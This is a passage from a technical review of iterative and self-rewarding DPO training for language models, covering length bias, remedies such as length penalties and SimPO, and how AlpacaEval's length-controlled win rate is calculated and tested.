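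The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44% over what the paper counts as three iterations. The first iteration is supervised fine-tuning, so the whole gain came from two rounds of DPO. Mean response length also rose, from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552 characters. Yuan and colleagues say that length may have contributed to the gain, but the paper reports no length-controlled win rate to check this. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models by growing margins.

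The model's judging also improved, mostly before the loop began. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 78.7% when Yuan and colleagues added 1,630 scoring examples to the supervised training, then to 80.4% and 81.7% after the first and second DPO rounds.

This is close to strict self-improvement, but it still relies on some outside help. The supervised training used 3,200 human-written examples, and human rankings determined which scoring examples to keep. Llama 2-Chat wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when training should stop.

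In this method, DPO trains the model only on responses. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training on judgements. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes up to 11 judgements of one response, then acts as a "meta-judge" and compares them two at a time. The best and worst judgements form an extra DPO pair.

Four rounds of training, with judgement pairs only in the first two, raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so training the judge accounts for about 4 of the 16.5 points gained. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without, each with a margin of error of about two points.

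Even after this training, the judge was mediocre. When GPT-4 consistently preferred one of two responses, the judge agreed with it only 59.5% of the time, excluding ties. But when the judge picked the best and worst of seven responses, GPT-4 also preferred the judge's best to its worst 79.3% of the time. Sampling several responses and training on the extremes can therefore make a weak judge usable.

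### The implicit reward as labeller

After DPO, a model can also rank responses without a judging prompt, because its implicit reward already gives each one a score. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) build on this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has completed one round of DPO. It samples 16 responses per prompt and scores them with

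$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \alpha |y|$$

where $\hat r$ is the current model's implicit reward, measured against the reference from its last DPO round, and $|y|$ is the response's length in characters. Without the second term, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. DICE sets $\alpha$ so that the average difference is close to zero. It also replays old data: in the main Zephyr runs, half of each round's pairs came from the original preference dataset, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned there.

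It may seem odd that a model can learn from a score it already contains. Suppose the first DPO round reached its exact optimum, $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. The implicit reward then equals $r$, up to a constant for each prompt. Leaving out the length term and the replay, a second round gives

$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1 \cdot \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}$$

Halving $\beta$ in the first round would have had the same effect, so in this idealised case the implicit reward adds no new information about which responses are good. Any further benefit must come from applying the old preferences to fresh responses, from the length term, or from the replayed pairs.

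Two rounds of DICE raised the LC win rate from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr-7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama-3-8B model. When the same models were prompted as judges instead, the loop reached only 14.1% and 21.8%. Most of the improvement came from the length term. After one round on Zephyr, the LC win rate was 13.3% with neither the length term nor replay, 15.9% with replay alone, 18.9% with the length term alone and 19.0% with both. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each method by its AlpacaEval 2.0 result, which probably inflates all these scores a little.

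They also tested the implicit reward as a labeller on 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses. It agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for an external reward model trained on 555,000 preferences. But the test favours the implicit reward, because the pairs came from DICE's training set and consisted of the responses that the implicit reward had scored highest and lowest. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* offers some independent evidence that a large external labeller is not automatically better. With a 34-billion-parameter reward model as labeller, the first round ended at an LC win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model judged itself.

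DICE needs no new outside labels, but GPT-4 rated the responses in its original dataset, UltraFeedback. None of these methods is strictly self-improvement, although Self-Rewarding comes closest.

| Method | Who writes the responses | What decides the winner | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel recipe | The model | PairRM | PairRM's preferences |
| DNO | The model and GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo's ratings | Ratings and answers |
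| SPIN | The model and the dataset's authors | The dataset answer always wins | Answers |
| Self-Rewarding | The model | Its own scores | Seed examples, prompts, choice of checkpoint |
| DICE | The model, plus replayed pairs | Its implicit reward | The labels from the first DPO round |

### How self-labelling reinforces errors

Labelling errors persist even with a strong outside labeller. Rosset and colleagues warn that a mistake in one round carries into all later ones and can be fixed only by returning to the round where it began. But a fixed labeller at least applies the same standard in every round. When a model labels its own responses, training also changes the labeller. Suppose a model slightly overrates confident wording. The responses it prefers will sound more confident than those it rejects, and DPO will make such wording more common. The updated model then judges the next batch,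 and nothing outside the loop corrects its standard.

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the meta-judge chose the judgement with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second, when its choice depended almost entirely on the score. DPO on these choices trained the judge to give higher scores. Its mean score for responses from the original model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, although that model had not changed. With most scores near the maximum, the judge had less room to distinguish good responses from better ones.

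*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports another warning sign. In ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral-7B, the prompted judge and the implicit reward disagreed on the labels for 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance.

They also ran self-rewarding on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a stronger starting model. Over three rounds, its raw win rate rose steadily from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its LC win rate peaked at 26.7% after the first round and then fell to 24.0%. Its mean response length grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters.

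Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to make the two internal signals agree. At each training step, the prompted judge and the implicit reward both estimate which of two responses is better. The pair enters the DPO loss only if both favor the same response. An additional loss pulls the two estimates together whenever either is confident enough. The prompted judge's estimate is averaged over two prompt templates and both orders of the responses.

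Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9% over three rounds. It ended at 10.7% with the prompted judge alone, 14.2% with the implicit reward alone, and 15.9% with Skywork, an external reward model.

Agreement explains only part of this gain. Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round, which started from an LC win rate of 18.5%, removing one component at a time. The win rate still reached 22.7% without the additional loss and 22.4% without the agreement filter and its continual relabelling. They did not repeat the earlier rounds, so the experiment does not show how much each component contributed to the full 14-point gain.

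Two signals from the same weights can also agree on a mistake, and training them to agree makes their agreement weaker evidence that a label is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore checked the labels against RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences. Labels on which both signals agreed were more accurate than those of either signal alone. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of the agreed labels rose over the rounds with the new method and fell with ordinary self-rewarding. These results are better evidence for the method than agreement itself. In a related proposal, Wang and colleagues look for consistency between the implicit rewards of different rounds.

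### What the theory of self-rewarding proves

In January 2026, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offered a mathematical explanation in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. Their model of the loop has no judging prompt. The reward for a response is simply its log-probability under the current policy, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. With exact training and a reset reference, each round then gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

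With $\beta = 1$, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model gives two responses probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct.

Fu and colleagues study how well this works with a limited number of sampled pairs, $n$ per round. They measure the model's lack of confidence by

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

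where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's likeliest response to a prompt. If that response always has a probability of 50%, $\kappa_t$ is 2. For long responses it can be enormous. A 100-token response in which every token has a probability of 90% has an overall probability of about 1 in 38,000.

Their first theorem concerns a single round. The trained model fails on a prompt if it gives its own most likely response a probability of 50% or less. In some hard cases, every self-rewarding algorithm fails on a share of prompts of at least roughly $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies considered, so a model that starts out very unsure needs a great many samples.

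The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the likeliest response has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the most likely response has on any prompt in any round, including the start. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. The proof assumes that both $c$ and $\gamma$ are above zero and that the set of policies contains the exact solution. It also requires a small $\beta$, at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss.

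Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, since the term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. Their definitions weaken this conclusion. Because $c$ covers the starting model too, $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. The second term is therefore no larger than the first even when $T = 1$, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. The remaining term, $1/\sqrt{nc}$, still depends on the prompt the starting model was least sure about.

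A stronger bound would still be about the model's confidence, not the quality of its responses. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. Sharpening should help where the model's most likely response is usually good, and it entrenches mistakes where it is not. The proof also assumes that all responses have the same length, so it cannot explain why responses from Yuan and colleagues' model more than doubled in length.

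## Why responses grow longer, and training methods that prevent it

Models trained with iterative DPO tend to write longer responses after each round, as Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model did. This happens partly because labellers tend to prefer longer responses, so the winners in the training pairs are longer on average. DPO also sums log-ratios over every token in a response, so even a tiny preference for length adds up over hundreds of tokens.

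Responses seem to grow even longer when the training pairs are sampled from the model itself. Shen and colleagues ran a single round of DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct with PairRM as the labeller. The trained model's responses on AlpacaEval 2.0 averaged 1,623 characters when other models had written the responses in the pairs, and 2,198 when it had written them itself. Two samples from one model often have very similar content, so length may be one of the few differences the labeller can judge.

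### How a small preference adds up

Written out token by token, the implicit reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Take a winner of 300 tokens and a loser of 200, and suppose that training makes every token in both of them 1% more likely than under the reference policy. The log-ratios are then about 3 and 2, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.1, although training has changed the two responses equally per token. If every token had become 1% less likely, the margin would be −0.1. The sum magnifies differences in length in either direction, and the labels determine which way training pushes. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this makes DPO's optimisation itself sensitive to length. Its modified loss shortened responses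 by 10–40%.

A second calculation illustrates how little bias is needed to lengthen responses. Suppose the starting model has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, so its responses average 100 tokens. The labeller's reward depends only on length, and each extra token adds 0.0002, so a response that is 100 tokens longer wins 50.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact optimum multiplies the probability of an $n$-token response by a factor proportional to $e^{0.002n}$. Each token before the end becomes only 0.2% more likely, but the average length rises to 125 tokens. Resetting the reference every round raises the average to 166 tokens after the second round and 247 after the third, whereas a fixed reference keeps it at 125.

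Real training stops well short of the exact optimum, but real labellers can have a much stronger preference for length. The effect also depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same bias would lengthen responses by only 4% in the first round.

### Length growth within one round

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured length growth in ordinary DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. Yet the DPO models wrote responses that were about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the training data, and longer when $\beta$ was lower.

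A comparison of each response's implicit reward with its length may help explain why responses grow longer. The two had little or no correlation on the training data, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on the model's own responses. The model had apparently extended a weak pattern in the data to lengths that the data did not cover.

Iterative DPO sends the overlong responses back to the labeller in the next round, but this corrects the growth in length only if the labeller ranks them lower. If it chooses them as winners, the following round will start from a higher average length.

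Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward before deriving the DPO loss. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

and the same steps as for ordinary DPO then give

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

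The length term acts as a penalty despite its plus sign. When the winning response is longer, the term already accounts for part of the labeller's preference, so the policy learns less from the pair than it does when the winner is shorter.

With the penalty, responses stayed much closer in length to the SFT model's. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The benefit was clearer in comparison with ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.5$, which also kept responses short. At the same length, penalised models with a lower $\beta$ had higher win rates, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The penalty let the model move further from the reference policy without making its responses longer.

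The penalty also changed how training progressed. On dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled response length within the first tenth of the first pass over the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, but its responses kept getting longer. The penalised model improved steadily over two passes and ended with a higher win rate and responses about half as long. A baseline can therefore seem to have stopped learning when it has only stopped gaining from longer responses. Park and colleagues tested mainly one small model. In an additional test on Microsoft's Phi-2, the penalty shortened responses by under 3% and barely changed the MT-Bench score.

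### A length penalty over three rounds

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied this loss in an iterative loop called iLR-DPO. Training started from openchat-3.5-0106, a 7-billion-parameter chat model based on Mistral-7B. The prompts came from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked several models' responses. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model trained on those rankings, provided the preference labels.

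The first round was ordinary DPO on the two top-ranked responses to each Nectar prompt. It had no length penalty, because the leading models on AlpacaEval 2.0 averaged about 2,000 characters per response and the starting model's responses were shorter. In the second and third rounds, the current model generated two responses to each prompt, the reward model chose the preferred one, and training used a length penalty of $\alpha = 0.02$. Each round started from the latest checkpoint and used it as the reference model.

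A penalty of 0.02 per token is substantial. If the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, the length term is 2, and the pair's weight at the first update is 0.12 instead of the usual 0.5. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.88. A pair that favors the shorter response by 100 tokens therefore starts with about seven times the weight of one that favors the longer response by the same margin.

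| Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| Round 1, no penalty | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| Round 2, with penalty | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Round 3, plain iterative DPO | 45.5% | 57.6% | About 5,600 |

After three rounds, the control, plain iterative DPO, produced responses almost three times as long as those of iLR-DPO. Its raw win rate was 7 points higher, but its LC win rate was 5 points lower. The comparison is fair to the control because Liu and colleagues chose $\beta$ for plain iterative DPO in each round and reused it for iLR-DPO.

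The LC win rate rose by 33 points, but plain iterative DPO achieved 28 of those. The length penalty added the other 5, and its main effect was to keep responses short. The 28 points came from the iterative loop and from a 34-billion-parameter reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings. That reward model gives the student some of the preferences of the GPT-4 model that later judges it. The final responses averaged almost exactly the same length as the opponent's, 2,049 characters, so the LC and raw win rates are nearly equal.

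iLR-DPO's results on other benchmarks were less favourable. On Arena-Hard, it scored 20.7%, above plain iterative DPO's 18.1% but below the 22.1% from a single round of DPO. On MT-Bench, it scored 7.02, compared with 6.41 for plain iterative DPO and 6.59 for the starting model.

On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.7% in the first round, fell to 66.4% in the second and ended at 65.8%. The penalty was introduced in the second round and could have removed useful working from the answers. But that round was also the first to train on the model's own responses, and Liu and colleagues report no GSM8K score for plain iterative DPO, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

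### Changing the labels, the pairs or the prompt

Instead of adding a length penalty to the loss, which leaves the labels unchanged, some methods correct the labels before training. DICE does this by subtracting a length term from its scores. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains a reward model whose scores depend less on length, then uses it to label pairs for ordinary DPO. This gave a higher win rate and better length control than Park and colleagues' penalised loss. Correcting the labels also makes training methods easier to compare, because they can all use the same corrected pairs.

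Another method is to leave the scores unchanged and consider length when choosing pairs. From the responses with scores close to the best, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* picks the shortest as the preferred one. This adds no computation, but it requires several good candidates of different lengths.

The way developers construct pairs can also create a length difference, even without a labeller. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined datasets that always take the winner from a stronger model and the loser from a weaker one. With Qwen3-4B's responses as winners and Qwen3-0.6B's as losers, the winner was longer in 82% of pairs, and the median difference over all pairs was 510 characters. A model can learn to tell such winners from losers by length alone. In a set of pairs from OLMo 2 models, the winner was longer in only 55% of pairs, but training on pairs with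 little length bias could still give poor results. The two models' responses also differed in style, and a simple classifier could tell them apart.

Developers can also control length through prompts. They can tell the labeller to prefer concise responses, which was enough to change the winner when Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO. They can also ask the model for responses of a set length when sampling candidates, so that the two responses in a pair differ less in length. But the model is then trained to write to a requested length, while most benchmark prompts don't request one. Shen and colleagues suggest controlling length during sampling and pair selection as possible remedies, but did not test them.

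### Averaging over tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the sum over tokens with an average. Their loss also drops the reference policy and requires the winner to lead by a target margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token that the policy gives to the winner and the loser.

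They compared it with DPO and with Park and colleagues' penalised loss in four settings, each with one round of training on UltraFeedback prompts. These are the LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with length penalty | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
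| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging from SimPO, its LC win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% on the first Mistral model and from 32.1% to 19.1% on the second, and the models produced long, repetitive text. This is strong evidence that SimPO needs averaging, but weaker evidence that DPO does. A longer text has a lower total probability because it has more tokens. DPO offsets this by dividing by the reference policy's probability, which is also lower for longer texts, but SimPO without averaging has no such offset.

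On held-out data, Meng and colleagues found that the correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. But the DPO models' responses were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses averaged 1,899 characters before training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. A single round of training therefore doesn't always lengthen responses, and shorter responses can't explain SimPO's advantage in this setting. Part of that advantage came from the target margin. Removing the margin lowered SimPO's LC win rate to 16.8% on the first Mistral model and 30.9% on the second.

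SimPO controlled length less well when Shen and colleagues used it in an iterative loop. Its scores rose quickly, but its responses became much longer than those of the other methods they tested. They conclude that length normalisation alone does not suit self-generated responses. This makes sense because averaging log-probabilities stops them from accumulating over tokens but doesn't correct labels that favour longer responses.

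The AIPO loss gives extra weight to pairs in which the reference policy already assigns the winner a higher probability than the loser. Since the reference usually gives shorter responses a higher total probability, this acts partly as a length penalty. In the AIPO experiments, stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length, so a method tested on only one model may control length less well on others.

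Another method averages DPO's log-ratios over the tokens of a response and keeps the reference policy. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, does this with $\beta = 5$. This value isn't directly comparable to the usual 0.1, which multiplies the sum of the log-ratios. Multiplying the average by 5 is the same as multiplying the sum by 0.1 for a 50-token response and by 0.01 for a 500-token response, so averaging lets the model move further from the reference policy on long responses. The averaged loss also no longer follows from the KL-penalised objective, whose exact solution depends on the probability of the whole response. *TELLER* (2026), which trains models to link table entries to a knowledge base, combines averaging with repeated rounds and treats stale data and length bias as separate problems.

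### Normalised rewards

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, use averaging mainly to address DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses. They define a length-normalised probability, $\bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Their method, N-DPO, averages DPO's log-ratios over tokens and adds the penalty

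$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Suppose the normalised probabilities start at 0.80 for the winner and 0.70 for the loser. If training moves them to 0.85 and 0.65, the total stays at 1.5 and there is no penalty. If both fall, to 0.70 and 0.50, there is one. N-SimPO adds the same term to SimPO. The LC win rates after one pass over UltraFeedback were:

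| Starting model | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 25.5% | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0% | 9.9% | 5.2% | 8.7% |

N-DPO beat DPO on all three models, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. The largest gain is a relative increase of 15%, although the paper's abstract gives more than 20%. N-SimPO scored slightly below SimPO on two of the three models. N-DPO also had an advantage over DPO on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. On Llama, DPO lowered the average score on these tests by 3.3 points, while N-DPO raised it by 3.0.

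Im and colleagues also ran N-DPO with $\lambda = 0$, which removes the penalty but keeps the averaging. This lowered the LC win rate by 0.7 to 1.9 points, so the penalty adds something beyond averaging. But N-DPO scored 29.4% on Llama in that comparison and 25.0% in the main one, and this 4.4-point difference is larger than its gain over DPO. They report no response lengths, so it is unknown whether N-DPO makes responses shorter. They also say that their analysis and penalty do not extend to online settings. N-DPO is a promising loss for a single round, but these experiments don't establish that it would control length over several rounds.

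### When the longer answer is better

All of these methods face the objection that a longer answer is sometimes better. It may include a step, caveat or example that a shorter answer leaves out, and a fixed penalty per token penalizes these as much as repetition. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that length and verbosity are not the same.

In one of the paper's examples, the length penalty removed repetition but did not make the answer more accurate. Asked why the moon is visible during the day, the model trained with plain iterative DPO gave a list of reasons, summarised it, then repeated much the same list twice more. The iLR-DPO model gave one list and stopped. However, the long answer correctly included that the moon is easy to see by day around its first and last quarters, while the short one put the best daytime visibility near the new moon, when the moon is hardest to see.

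Preference labels alone can't determine how much a model should favour length. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) add a parameter to the DPO loss for each annotator's bias towards a chosen attribute, such as length. They prove that differences between annotators' biases can be identified from their votes, but the bias they all share can't. If every annotator favours long responses equally, the votes look exactly as they would if long responses were better. Developers therefore have to decide how much the trained model should favour length. By default, the method keeps the reference policy's rate of long responses. On a dataset with 227 human annotators, it removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality.

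The original votes alone cannot show whether longer responses add content or padding. One test would be to remove the repetition from long responses while keeping every claim. If judges still prefer the originals, they are rewarding padding. If they have no preference between those versions but prefer the originals when claims are removed, the extra length carried content. Accuracy on questions with known answers is a further check, since padding should not increase it.

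Shorter responses can also be worse in ways that measuring length does not detect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

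That experiment did not use DPO, but the same trade could occur with DPO. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without replacing it with another. They recommend testing the trained model's own responses for changes in confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), as well as length and correctness.

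## How the length-controlled win rate is calculated

AlpacaEval's developers at first made no correction for response length, because people, like the GPT-4 judge, tended to prefer longer responses. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, crd-workers chose the longer of two responses 64% of the time, and the original GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. But once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, model developers could raise their scores by making responses longer. The leaderboard has used the length-controlled (LC) win rate by default since 12 March 2024.

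The length-controlled (LC) win rate is a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if the responses were equally long. Nobody rewrites the responses to the same length, and the judge makes no new comparisons, so the metric does not measure quality at matched length.

### The regression

Dubois and colleagues assume that a model affects the judge's preference in two ways: directly, through the quality of its responses, and indirectly, through their length. They want to estimate the direct effect alone. For each instruction $x$, they model the probability that the judge prefers the tested model $m$ to the opponent $b$ as

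$$q(x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_x}{s_m}\Big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term is the tested model's overall advantage or disadvantage, which is the same for every instruction.

In the length term, $\Delta_x$ is the length of the tested model's response minus the length of the opponent's, and $s_m$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function rises steeply around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so the first few hundred extra characters affect the term more than the next few hundred. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly the judge's preference varies with length for the tested model.

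In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the instruction's difficulty for the opponent, and its coefficient measures how much that difficulty affects the result. A model might lose badly to GPT-4 Turbo on coding but nearly match it on recipes. The term accounts for some of this variation between instructions, which makes the estimates of the other terms more precise, but it does not correct a bias.

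To get the LC win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all 805 instructions:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

This form was chosen so that the result would still behave like a win rate. It always lies between 0% and 100%, and a model scores exactly 50% against itself. If model A has an LC win rate of 30% against model B, B has 70% against A. The fitted coefficients also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, even if the judge has never compared them.

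### A worked example

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.85, a length coefficient of 0.6 and an instruction term of zero. If every response is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the length term is $0.6 \times \tanh(1) = 0.46$. The predicted raw win rate is $\sigma(-0.85 + 0.46) = 40\%$. Without the length term it is $\sigma(-0.85) = 30\%$, which is the LC win rate. The difference of ten percentage points is the estimated effect of length.

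| Length difference, in standard deviations | Length term | Predicted raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.46 | 21% | 30% |
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 43% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 44% | 30% |

Restoring the instruction term changes the result only slightly. If half the instructions add 0.5 to the model term and half subtract 0.5, the predictions at equal length are 41% and 21%, and the LC win rate is 31%.

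The length coefficient does not distinguish padding from useful content. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo compare original responses with versions that repeated the same text three times. The repetitive versions lost more often than they won, but responses written to a prompt asking for more detail won more often than the originals. The judge therefore seems to favor longer responses at least partly because they usually contain more information, and setting the length term to zero removes the credit for that information too. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their metric assumes one wants to compare models as if their responses were equally long.

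### Fitting the coefficients

Dubois and colleagues fit the regression to the judge's probabilities in two stages. They first fit all the leaderboard models together, with the coefficient on difficulty fixed at one, to get a single difficulty estimate for each instruction. They then keep these estimates and fit each model separately, using its 805 judgements to estimate only the model term, the length coefficient and the coefficient on difficulty.

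Each model has its own fit, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. Re-estimating the difficulties with each addition would make them slightly more accurate, but it would also keep changing the published scores.

Because the fits are separate, the correction for length also differs between models. If a model's longer responses happen to be its best ones, its length coefficient will be high and its LC win rate will fall further below its raw win rate.

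A developer could exploit this by cutting short the responses that are likely to lose. Suppose a model keeps a tenth of its responses at full length, which win 40% of the time, and cuts the rest to a few characters, which always lose. Its raw win rate is 4%. But the regression could attribute the losses to the short length of the responses and predict an LC win rate of about 40%, which is how often the model wins when its responses are as long as the opponent's.

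To limit this, Dubois and colleagues add weak regularisation, which penalises large values of the length coefficient. The regression then attributes poor results to length only if the model term cannot explain them. They tested it on GPT-4 responses, truncating all except those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. The LC win rate was 25.9% without regularisation and 12.2% with it, still more than three times the raw rate. Regularisation had almost no effect on the scores of ordinary models.

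### Testing the metric

Dubois and colleagues first tested whether a model could still change its score by writing more or less. They prompted six models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with those from the standard prompt.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to verbose | Difference in points | LC win rate, concise to verbose | Difference in points |
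|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% to 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 13.7% to 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% to 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% to 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% to 22.0% | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 0.9 | 4.5% to 6.8% | 2.3 |

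For GPT-4 Turbo, the difference between the concise and verbose prompts fell from 41 points to 10. Across the six models, the normalised standard deviation of the scores fell from 25% to 10%. But much of this improvement came from GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the difference barely shrank, from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly.

Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, since a model told to be concise can leave out something useful. But a developer can still gain several points by choosing the right length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the LC win rate of a Llama-3-8B model trained to obey length limits ranged from 23% to 29% when only the limit changed.

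The second test compared AlpacaEval's rankings with those of human voters on Chatbot Arena. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, length control raised the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07 for this improvement, so it could be due to chance. Dubois and colleagues note that Arena voters probably have biases of their own.

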